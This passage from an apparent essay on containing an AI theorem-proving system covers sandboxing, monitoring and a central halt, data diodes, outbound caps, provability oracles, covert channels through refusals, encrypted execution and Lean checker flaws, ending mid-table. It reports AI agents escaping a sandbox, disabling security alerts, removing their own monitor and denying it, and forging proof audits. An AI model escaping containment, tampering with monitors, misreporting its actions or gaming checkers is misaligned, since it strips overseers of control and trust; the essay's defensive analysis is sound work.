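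That sentence has two qualifications, "easily" and "while hiding". The agents did find routes, so the claim depends on the monitors as much as on the barriers. But the test was probably harder for the defence than a real escape would be, because a contained model normally would not have the code and settings of the system containing it.

The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on, which is encouraging but mainly reflects what those agents could find. OpenAI expects future models to discover weaknesses unknown today. It has therefore reserved computing power for continuous attacks on its own systems, and it now considers the results when deciding whether a training run may proceed. A smaller organisation with a proof system could hardly afford a campaign of this size, but it would benefit from the fixes that OpenAI contributed to open-source software.

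### Monitoring and the central halt

If a barrier may fail, someone has to notice quickly and be able to stop the models. OpenAI first uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They refer suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts go to people, whom OpenAI expects to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

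In August the company estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varied widely between workloads. At that rate, an operator with a fixed number of processors could use about 83% of them (1 ÷ 1.2) for research and would need the rest for monitoring.

OpenAI tested the expanded system on a recording of the July incident. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The system probably did better on this test than it would on a new incident, since OpenAI had used the July incident to improve its monitoring. The September breach is better evidence because nobody had prepared for it. The system flagged that breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

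The response was much slower than the detection. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

In November OpenAI announced a central halt called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

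1. A researcher's job requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends the number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The inference engine then refuses all further requests from it.

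The models can produce output for at most 35 seconds after the halt order, because the inference engine briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request. The engine also rejects all requests if Control Room goes down. An attack on the halt system would therefore stop the research, which is the safer way to fail.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers keep changing the code of their own jobs, which makes that code a poor place for a critical protection. A contained proof system should also have its check in the inference engine. But refusing further output stops only the model. A program the model has already started in its sandbox might keep running, so the operators also need to shut down the sandbox.

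Monitors need protection from the models too. In early October, during internal programming work, one OpenAI agent switched off alerts to the security team, and another removed its own monitoring module and then denied doing so. Clubic reports that OpenAI concluded both had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission. Both cases occurred outside the closed training environment, but an AI that can edit its monitor could do the same there.

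OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security, according to TechCentral.ie. But when METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to Diario TI, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the fixes.

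### Air gaps and data diodes

The models on OpenAI's cluster cannot reach the live internet, but the cluster still has network connections to the outside, so it is not air-gapped. Researchers run their experiments from elsewhere, and some of the monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

An air gap would have kept both 2026 breaches inside the building, because a wrong setting cannot open a connection where there is no cable. Even with an air gap, the models in July could still have taken over machines within the cluster. Operators also have to trust the people who carry drives in and out, the drives themselves, and whoever checked that no machine contains a wireless transmitter.

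A data diode is a less drastic measure: hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end, so no software error can reverse the flow of data.

A diode that points inward lets operators send in questions, papers and orders to stop, but the models can't send anything back through it. One that points outward lets logs and results leave but blocks replies. A model could still send a harmful message through the outward diode, but it could not exchange messages with an outside machine or adjust an attack based on the machine's responses. The July models made many such adjustments.

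Operators who want data to move both ways might install one diode in each direction. The pair works as an ordinary two-way connection if an outside machine automatically answers what comes out and sends the answer back in. To prevent this, either a person must approve what goes in, or the outside ends of the two diodes must connect to machines that cannot communicate with each other.

Diodes are awkward for everyday computing because most network software needs replies. The sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so it has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once. A login service cannot work across a single diode, so the cluster would need its own copy. Metrics and alerts suit a diode better because they only have to travel outward.

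### A cap on outbound data

A rate cap limits how much data can leave, whereas an outward diode or a firewall rule that allows a connection does not. If a device at the edge of the cluster lets out at most 1 gigabyte a day and the model's weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), a complete copy would take 1,000 days to leave. The table compares this with smaller items and a stricter cap, assuming that data leaves at a steady rate.

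| What leaves | At 1 gigabyte a day | At 1 megabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file of 1 terabyte | 1,000 days | about 2,700 years |
| Riemann proof, at about 680 megabytes | 16 hours | 680 days |
| Short proof of 10 kilobytes | under 1 second | 14 minutes |
| Key of 256 bits | at once | 3 seconds |

Under the looser cap, even the enormous Riemann proof would get out within a day, while the weights would take almost three years. Short messages, such as keys, would get out almost at once. An instruction to an accomplice or a recipe for something dangerous fits in a few kilobytes, as do most useful proofs.

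The 1,000-day estimate is also somewhat optimistic. If the models stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality, the file would shrink to a quarter of its size and could be sent out in 250 days. Ten connections with separate caps of 1 gigabyte a day could carry the original file out in 100 days, so the cap should cover all connections combined, including logs and metrics. The device that counts the data should sit where the models cannot reach it.

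A cap is most useful in combination with monitoring, because it limits what can leave before somebody stops the models:

```
largest leak = cap × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)
```

If detecting a breach took 15 minutes, deciding took the full 30 minutes and halting took 35 seconds, the models would have about 46 minutes to send data out. At 1 gigabyte a day, they could send about 32 megabytes, or 0.003% of the weight file. The two and a half hours of the September run would allow about 104 megabytes. The limit would not stop them from sending out keys, since about a million keys fit in 32 megabytes.

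The cap also limits how much the operators can read from outside. If 1,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes a token, they produce about 17 gigabytes of text a day, far more than the cap allows. The automatic monitors would have to run inside the cluster and send out only alerts and short extracts, and anyone who wanted to read everything would have to go inside.

### What isolation costs

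Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would practically mean installing the research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever else the centres are. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he also doubted the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

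The objection is fairly strong for the development of new models. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, and that training needs many different tools and resources. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer still considered the problem tractable. OpenAI's compromise is to let people work remotely while the models can access only the offline copy. This avoids moving the staff, but somebody could misconfigure any of the remaining connections.

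Despite the expense, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, called for air-gapped networks after the July incident. But ZURB's *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face* quotes her as predicting that companies will not pay for them "until they're forced to". Adler's remark about acting alone may explain why. A company that isolates its models bears the whole cost, while outsiders such as Hugging Face get much of the benefit.

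OpenAI wrote in August that the new security requirements behind its partial isolation had caused great cost and delays to research. At that time, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and its largest planned training run was on hold. The September breach then stopped its most advanced training for another 11 days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds paperwork by recommending structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, continues.

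Some of this protection ends when a model leaves the research stage. Once OpenAI's staff use a model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and live monitoring. An organisation that wants a contained proof system must therefore keep the system isolated for as long as it is in use, even after the models have passed their safety tests.

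An air gap is less of a burden for proofs than for most other work. The operators can copy a finished model into the cluster once, along with Lean, Mathlib and a library of papers, and they do not need thousands of people to keep changing the environment. After that, a conjecture goes in as a few lines of code and the result comes out as a file. A small on-site staff could carry both on drives once a day, so an air gap may well be practical for a proof system even if Adler is right about the laboratories that train the models.

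## Can the system be limited to saying whether a theorem has been proved?

The file that comes out of an isolated cluster can be as small as the operators like, and the smallest useful one holds a single bit. A design called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle releases only that. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the standard list of axioms for mathematics, and an oracle, in writing about AI safety, is a system that can only answer questions. The design has four steps:

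1. People fix the theorem before the AI starts work.
2. The AI sends a formal proof to a checker and to nobody else.
3. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The operators destroy the proof unread. (The original proposal called for thermite.)

A sound checker outputs 1 only if the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the AI sends. If the theorem does follow, the AI can produce a 1 by sending a proof or a 0 by withholding it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 post that develops the idea, points out that a 0 could therefore mean that the theorem is false or that the AI failed or refused to prove it.

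Operators can reduce the ambiguity by also asking for a proof of the opposite statement. The report can then be "proved", "disproved" or "neither". But if the axioms are consistent, a statement and its opposite can't both be proved, so the AI still has at most two possible reports to choose between for any given statement.

The operators destroy the proof because a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and an AI can send a message by choosing among them.

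### Is one bit worth having?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that this system might be safe, but objected that it would be nearly useless. Researchers in his own field, the theory of how to build AI with stable goals, almost never have an exact theorem and need to know only whether it follows from the axioms. Most of their work is finding the right statement to prove. He guessed that such a system would have advanced some areas of mathematics by decades, but his own field by perhaps a month. An AI that proposed its own theorems would be more useful, but its proposals would again let it send out a lot of information, and a proposed design for an AI could contain a trap.

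Yudkowsky was asking whether the answers could help protect the world from other dangerous AIs, which is a much higher standard than whether mathematicians would want them. Mathematicians also have a better supply of exact questions than he did. For example, AI solved hundreds of open problems in the autumn of 2026, and many of them had been stated decades earlier.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was ready, but the verdict gave mathematicians little information. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that they had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Somebody who was already 99% sure gains less than 0.02 bits from hearing "proved". A verdict gives more information when experts are divided. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published a proof that, according to the Navier–Stokes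 equations, a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Mathematicians had tried for decades to settle whether this could happen.

A provability oracle, which outputs only one bit to indicate whether a theorem has been proved, cannot convey the ideas behind the proof. Even the full Riemann proof did not make its ideas clear at once. Alpöge warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. But Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that when mathematicians took apart OpenAI's earlier proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas in a new combination. A provability oracle would not have shown them that combination.

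This limit would also have prevented the collaboration that produced the Riemann proof. In the announcement reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work towards a simpler setting he already understood. Claude then suggested, among many other things, how long a crucial chain of transformations should be. Nobody can steer an AI in this way without seeing some of its work.

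The objection seems to overlook one use of the oracle. A mathematician whose plan for a proof has twenty lemmas could ask the oracle about each one and learn which hold. If they all do, and the theorem follows from them, the mathematician has an outline of a proof that a person designed and can understand, without having read anything the AI wrote. The lemmas have to be stated exactly, but that is a normal part of formalising a proof.

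The bit also reveals something about the AI's abilities. Yudkowsky noted that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters did not expect one until 2035, and he compared the announcement to a private company revealing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The word "proved" alone would have justified most of his alarm, if outsiders had believed it. Operators who want to keep a system's abilities secret should therefore treat even this output as sensitive.

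### From theorems to certificates

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* extends the oracle to every problem in the class NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a checker can confirm quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is "Does this theorem have a formal proof of at most a million lines?", where the certificate is the proof. Another is "Is 91 composite?", where 7 is a certificate because a checker can confirm that it divides 91.

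When the AI has a proof, it gives it to the checker as a certificate, and only the confirmed "yes" leaves the system. A "no" is harder to check. To show that a theorem has no proof under a million lines, the AI would have to rule out every possible proof within that limit, and in general nobody knows a short certificate for that. People outside the system therefore generally can't tell whether a "no" is true or the AI is refusing to provide a proof.

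Interactive proofs remove much of this difficulty. The AI answers a series of questions from a simple program, the verifier, instead of sending one certificate. The verifier chooses the questions partly at random. Suppose the AI claims that no setting of two yes-or-no variables makes the formula "x and y" true. This is false, because the formula is true when x and y are both 1. The verifier replaces the formula with the polynomial xy, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The AI's claim then becomes that the values of xy at the four settings add up to 0.

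1. The verifier asks for the total over y = 0 and y = 1, written as a straight line in x. The correct line is x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the false claim. The AI has to send another line, such as 2x − 1, whose values there add up to 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x out of about a billion. The false line agrees with the correct one only at x = 1. At any other number, say 5, the AI is now committed to a false value, 9 instead of 5.
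3. The verifier asks for xy at x = 5 as a line in y. The correct line is 5y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The AI needs a total of 9, so it sends another false line, such as 9y.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3, and calculates xy itself. It gets 15, while the AI's line gives 27, so it rejects the claim.

The AI's lie goes undetected only if one of the two random numbers falls where a false line meets the correct one, a chance of about 2 in a billion. Real protocols do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. A formula with 100 variables needs about 100 rounds, although it has 2¹⁰⁰ settings. The AI must not learn the random numbers in advance, and the whole exchange stays inside the environment.

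The problems that have such interactive proofs (the class IP) are exactly the problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took (the class PSPACE). This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. Checking that there is no shorter proof is one of these problems, because a computer could try all the shorter proofs one by one and reuse the same memory.

The protocol is easy for the verifier but may be hard for the AI, and the 2022 post leaves open how much extra work the AI would have to do. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, explain that people did not use these protocols because the standard provers tried every possibility, which is hopeless even for small problems. They built a protocol on binary decision diagrams, a common method of automated reasoning, so that the prover's extra time grows only in proportion to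 the time it needs to solve the problem anyway. In their tests, the chance of accepting a false answer was at most 1 in 10 billion, and each repetition of the check multiplies that limit by the same factor.

A newer protocol covers a broader family of proofs but is poorly suited to containing a hostile AI. In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) certify the answer "this formula has no solution" for the kind of proof that modern solvers produce. The provers took about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver on formulas with up to 250 variables. The protocol relies on two provers that cannot exchange messages, or on one that, for part of the test, keeps no memory of earlier questions. Czerner and colleagues note that a verifier cannot check either condition, so such protocols protect against errors but not against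 an adversary. The 2023 protocol makes no such assumption, so it is the better model for containment. Both are a long way from handling an open conjecture.

### Answers that leave no choice

With interactive proofs, operators can get more than "yes" or "no" from the system and still leave the AI almost no choice over what it sends. The 2022 post suggests asking for the shortest certificate, with ties broken alphabetically. Only one certificate qualifies, so the AI can either supply it or fail.

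Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, give this idea an exact form. For every question x that has a solution, there must be one official solution s(x), and two conditions must hold:

```
some honest prover:   verifier outputs s(x)              with probability ≥ 2/3
every prover:         verifier outputs s(x) or nothing   with probability ≥ 2/3
```

Repetition can bring both probabilities as close to 1 as the operators want. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a powerful prover can always convince a verifier that a certificate is the alphabetically first one, if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem. They also show that a fixed number of rounds is very unlikely to be enough for the hardest problems in NP. For problems that computers can already solve efficiently, the prover in most of the protocols in *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic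 Proofs* (2019) takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the best known deterministic algorithm needs.

Yes-or-no questions can pick out a single answer. Suppose the operators know that 91 is composite and want its smallest factor above 1. Any composite number has a factor above 1 that is no larger than its square root, which here is about 9.5, so the answer lies between 2 and 9. Each question can halve these eight possibilities, so three questions are enough.

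| Is the smallest factor at most... | Answer | Certificate | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5? | No | 91 = 7 × 13, and both are prime and above 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 7? | Yes | 7 divides 91 | 6, 7 |
| 6? | No | 91 = 7 × 13, and both are prime and above 6 | 7 |

Factoring is unusually convenient because a "no" answer also has a short certificate, the number's prime factorization. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and a program can quickly test that 7 and 13 are prime. Every factor of 91 above 1 is a product of some of these primes, so none can be 5 or less. For most other problems in NP, a "no" answer would need an interactive proof.

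If the AI could name any factor, it could convey one bit by choosing between 7 and 13, but here the only possible answer is 7. The AI can still refuse to answer any of the three questions, but the verifier can ask all three inside the environment and send the release gate either the final 7 or nothing. An outside observer then sees one of two outcomes, so the AI can convey at most one bit by refusing, however many questions the search took.

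Even a unique answer can be dangerous, because the same procedure would also output the smallest factor of a number that a bank's encryption relies on.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how operators could extract a whole proof in this way in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). They ask whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the answer is "yes". Then they ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, whether one begins with 1, and so on through the text. This takes about two questions per bit, or roughly ten billion questions for a proof as long as the Riemann one.

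Christiano also sketched a much faster method, which would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. The verifier uses about 40 of them to find the proof's length by repeated halving. It then adds random conditions, each of which rules out about half of the remaining proofs, and uses another 40 or so questions to find how many conditions leave just one proof. The text leaves only after that. But the AI has to find a proof that meets all the random conditions, which may be far harder than finding any proof at all.

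The demand for the shortest proof has a similar flaw. In the discussion below the post, Christiano conceded that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might well be unable to show that its proof was the shortest, or even to find the shortest one. About three lines of Lean take up 1,000 bits, and there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length. The theorem IP = PSPACE guarantees that a proof of minimality exists, but producing it may take more computation than any real machine can do. Unique answers are therefore realistic for factors and other short certificates with a special structure, but probably not for a long proof of an open conjecture.

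### What refusals can carry

Once the answers are fixed, the AI can still delay or refuse. The gate can easily handle delay by always reporting at a set time. Refusal is harder to handle because an honest AI will also sometimes fail to prove a theorem.

Suppose the operators draw up a list of 1,000 questions in advance, each with a single correct answer. If they stop at the first refusal, the AI can only choose which question to refuse, or refuse none. That makes 1,001 outcomes, or about 10 bits. If they carry on after refusals, the AI can answer or refuse each question separately, which allows up to 1,000 bits. Other rules fall between these two. The last column of the table shows what the operators would get from an honest AI that has a 90% chance of solving any given question.

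| Rule | Possible outcomes | Most the refusals can carry | Answers from an honest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first refusal | 1,001 | 10 bits | about 9 |
| Stop at the fifth refusal | about 8.3 trillion | 43 bits | about 45 |
| Never stop | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits | about 900 |

The strict rule wastes nearly the whole list even when the AI has done nothing wrong, and open conjectures would produce failures much more often than one time in ten. The loosest rule would let out almost four 256-bit keys. Operators who keep secrets out of the environment can probably use a loose rule without worrying about leaks. Their remaining concern is that an AI could use refusals to influence people.

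An AI might withhold some answers so that its questioners turn to other questions, and so guide them step by step towards a plan of its own. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* treats this as a potentially fatal problem and offers two replies. Operators can give problems of different estimated difficulty to several AIs, and retire or modify any AI that fails where it should succeed. They can also commit in advance to a rule for choosing the next question based on earlier results. But the post gives a reason to doubt each reply. Nobody can reliably predict how hard an open problem is, and a rule fixed in advance might be too rigid to lead to anything important.

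The second doubt applies mainly to the post's own goal of preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. A mathematics institute with a fixed list of conjectures has less to lose from rigidity. With only 1,001 possible outcomes, it can also decide beforehand how to respond to each one, such as the AI refusing question 400. It couldn't do that for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes.

Christiano's 2010 post proposed making refusal unattractive instead. A fresh AI would answer each question, and the operators would reward it for providing a proof and punish it for failing to. The AI couldn't falsely report success, because it would have to submit the proof to a checker. It could only lie by falsely reporting failure, and an AI that cared most about its own reward would never do that.

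Readers objected that the AIs could coordinate without communicating, since each could work out what others in the same position would do. If they all denied having a proof until the questions pointed to one containing a harmful message, the operators would end up with that proof. Christiano at first replied that no AI would gain by sacrificing itself. But an AI might do so if it expected a reward from a later AI that its denial had helped to escape. He eventually added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

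The plot succeeds because the scheme counts a failure to find a proof as a "no". In the factor example, suppose the operators asked for any factor of 91 up to 90 and accepted a "no" without a certificate. The AI could deny that there was a factor below 13, and the search would arrive at 13 instead of 7. If every "no" also needs a certificate, the AI cannot certify that false denial. It can hide the 7 only by visibly refusing to answer, which stops the search. Interactive proofs therefore extend the range of questions and also supply the certified "no" answers that the scheme needs to make its answer unique.

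### Low-bandwidth oracles

Many useful questions have no certificates. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose making a system safe by limiting it to a short list of permitted answers. They assume the worst case, in which the AI wants to escape and some possible answer would persuade people to release it. The operators must therefore keep every such answer off the list. One way is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, though this estimate would be largely guesswork.

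The AI's reward must depend only on its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous together. Two AIs could do the same. Suppose operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, but need 10 bits for the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one AI for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would be within the limit, but together they could form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the arrangement safe only if the operators can verify the first half, reward the first AI and shut it down before they start the second.

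Questions with certificates meet that condition. If the answer is a factor, the first AI can show the checker a whole factor that begins with the 5 bits in question, and the checker can confirm it without releasing the rest. Theorems also have the advantage that reading the answer doesn't change whether the theorem is true. By contrast, an oracle that predicts which company's shares will rise may cause the rise, because investors act on the prediction.

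Armstrong later argued in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break Oracles* that many low-bandwidth oracles could together assemble the design of a dangerous AI, even without communicating, in the hope that it would reward them all. He added that whether this happens depends on how the oracles make decisions, their incentives and the precautions around them. The threat is hard to rule out when oracles choose from a list of permitted answers that nobody can check. With certified unique answers, each oracle can contribute only the choice between answering and refusing, so a thousand oracles have no more than the 1,000 bits in the table. That is enough for a short message, so operators should count refusals across all the AIs they run rather than separately for each one.

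### Running the AI under encryption

All these limits apply to the official answer. They do nothing about the heat, radio emissions and other physical traces of the computation. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed to deal with those by means of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's program and its input, and keep the decryption key well away from the machine.
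2. The machine runs the encrypted program. Everything it handles, including the result, stays encrypted.
3. A checker, also running under encryption, tests the AI's proof and produces an encrypted 1 or 0.
4. The operators decrypt that one bit and delete everything else.

As long as the encryption holds and the key is safe, radio signals from the machine carry nothing that anyone could use. If the AI could affect the outside world in any detectable way, an observer could tell its run from that of a harmless program, which would amount to breaking the encryption.

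Christiano's more ambitious idea was to have the boxed AI design a safe AI and the filter confirm that it is safe. Yudkowsky replied that people who could verify the safety of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence could almost certainly build a safe one themselves. This objection doesn't apply to theorem proving, because proof checkers already exist.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *FHE Can't Save Us*, a critique of the idea, estimates that homomorphic encryption multiplies the computation needed by 1,000 to 1,000,000. An hour of ordinary computing would then take between 42 days and 114 years on the same machine. The post's own example implies a factor in the billions, since multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about nine seconds instead of nanoseconds. With several breakthroughs in hardware and algorithms, the factor might fall to between 10 and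 100. The critique mostly considers encrypting a model's training as well, which a proof system would not need, but even running a large model this slowly is not feasible today.

The guarantee also depends on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. This is a concern because the contained system's job is to find new mathematics, which could include efficient ways to solve those problems.

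*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, posted in July 2026, recommends secure multi-party computation instead, a technique from the 1980s that needs no such assumption. The operators split every secret number among three machines by choosing a random line whose value at zero is the secret and giving each machine a different point from elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the secret, but one alone reveals nothing about it. The machines can add and multiply numbers in this form, which is enough to run any program without revealing it to any of them. In a demonstration with the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid of cells, the protected version took about three times as long as the ordinary one.

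A grid of cells is a very small program compared with a language model, which performs trillions of multiplications, and the machines have to exchange messages for almost every one. The simple version of the protocol also assumes that all three machines follow the rules and don't leak their points, including through radio emissions. A receiver that picked up the signals of two machines could combine their points and recover the secret. The machines would therefore have to be far apart or shielded, and an operator who can arrange that could shield an ordinary cluster for much less.

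## Can the proof checker be trusted with input from a hostile AI?

Every design that releases only the word "proved" depends on the proof checker, which has to read what the AI wrote. An AI can get that word released by proving the theorem or by exploiting a flaw in the checker. A serious flaw might let the AI take over the checker's machine, which may be the last one before the release gate.

An AI can learn to trick the checker without being hostile. Developers train models by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, so a successful trick earns the same reward as a real proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post about flaws in Lean, warns that this kind of training could produce models that are good at deceiving people as well as checkers.

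### From text to proof term

Around its small kernel, Lean has a large outer system. This includes the elaborator, which translates what an author writes into a proof term, an expression in a much simpler language. The kernel checks only this term. Take a proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
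  · exact h.left
```

The word "by" introduces instructions for the elaborator to split the goal into two halves, then prove each half from the assumption h. The elaborator follows them to build the term `And.intro h.right h.left`. Under the kernel's rules, `And.intro` turns proofs of two statements into a proof of both. The kernel confirms that `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p, so the whole term proves "q and p". If the elaborator had swapped the halves, the term would prove "p and q" instead, and the kernel would reject it.

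*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration that used Lean, explains that the outer language can in principle generate incorrect deductions, but the kernel checks the result, so the outer system can be large and users can extend it freely. This freedom is a problem for containment because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is reading it, so anyone who opens an AI's proof in the ordinary way is running the AI's code. That code can change what the notation means, write to the disk or tamper with the machine's copy of Lean.

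### Three ways to get a misleading "proved"

The kernel may have a soundness bug, a flaw that lets it accept a proof term that breaks the rules. Programmers usually demonstrate one by using it to prove the statement False. Every statement follows from False, so a single soundness bug is enough to "prove" anything.

Even if the kernel is perfect, the AI may compromise the software around it. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a project that combined AI search with Lean proofs, originally relied on a report in Lean's build log to audit its proofs. The researchers told AI agents to attack the system, and the agents found that a proof file could forge this report. The audit accepted a proof of False. The project now uses a separate program to inspect each proof's dependencies directly.

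Finally, the proof may be valid while the specification says something other than what people meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Somebody might write it like this:

```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q, n < p ∧ p < q ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

The condition (p − q)² ≤ 4 looks as if it requires the two primes to differ by at most 2, but it always holds. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, and p is smaller than q, so p − q is always 0. The statement therefore requires only two different primes above n, such as 101 and 1,009 when n = 100. An AI could prove it by using Euclid's argument twice, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

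*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) suggests that the verifier should check the answer and a person should check the question. That is manageable for one theorem, but harder for a long list that an AI translated into Lean. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences, which an AI agent had formalised. A second checking tool did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. Adamczewski thinks it likely that other statements are wrong too, and that the wrong ones are easier to settle.

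If an AI settles faulty statements more often than correct ones, faulty statements will be overrepresented among its successes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are faulty, and that an AI settles 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. The checker then accepts 45 proofs about faulty statements and 285 about correct ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% of the statements to about 14% of the accepted proofs. People should therefore review a specification again after the AI has solved it, especially if the proof was surprisingly easy.

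Human reviewers also need to read the definitions behind a theorem's statement. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that only a reader can settle whether Mathlib's definition of a function is the one mathematicians have in mind. OpenAI's October 2026 catalogue of Lean proofs listed its own review status as unchecked.

### Checking an untrusted proof

Lean's official guide classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. For serious risks it recommends a tool called comparator, which works in four steps:

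1. A person writes the theorem in a separate file that the AI cannot change.
2. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, where any code in the file runs.
3. It exports the proof terms as plain data, which cannot run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it passes the data through the kernel again and confirms that the proof establishes exactly the person's statement.

Comparator also takes a list of permitted axioms, the statements that a proof may assume without proving. The example settings from Lean permit only the three standard ones. Without such a list, an AI could declare the theorem itself an axiom instead of proving it.

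Models have produced accepted proofs with a similar gap. Lean has a placeholder for unfinished parts of a proof, and it records the placeholder as an extra axiom. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) audited a model that had apparently solved 18 of 659 competition problems. Eight of the proofs depended on the placeholder, so the model had solved only ten.

The theorem's definitions must be locked along with its statement. If an AI could redefine "prime" to mean "odd", it could easily prove the twin prime conjecture. Adamczewski used a checking tool that rejects any proof that changes a definition the theorem depends on, and divided the work among three containers without network access. The model works in the first, a clean copy of Lean compiles the proof in the second, and the checking tool examines the result in the third. Only the text of the proof leaves the model's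 container, so the model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Operators still have to trust the kernel, the checking tool and the isolation between containers.

Containers are a weak barrier, so a contained research system should compile and check proofs on separate computers. Compiling a proof runs the AI's code, so the operators should expect that computer to be compromised and wipe it after each proof. The checking computer then receives only inert data over a one-way link, but it also needs limits on time and memory. Since August 2026, Lean's kernel has by default refused to compute whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, because even a very short proof could otherwise make it compute an enormous one. Such limits can also block valid proofs. Adamczewski's tool rejected two because it ran out of resources.

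Operators can also use several kernels. According to Lean's documentation, comparator can run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, alongside the official one. A false proof then gets through only if both kernels accept it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) introduced another kernel, written in Lean itself, on the grounds that soundness bugs tend to come from errors the developer never thought of and so never tested for. Slides from Lean (2026) list four kernels and describe a public site where anyone can submit another. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, and the release gate should stay shut until somebody finds the bug.

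### The soundness bugs of 2026

In December 2025, *The Equational Theories Project* described soundness bugs as rare but not non-existent. But between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for at least eight flaws that could lead Lean to accept a false proof. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list five of them, and those for version 4.33.1 (2026) add three. The table shows the flaws whose finders are known, and one that the security firm Trail of Bits reported.

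| Fix released | Who found the flaw | What was wrong | What still caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
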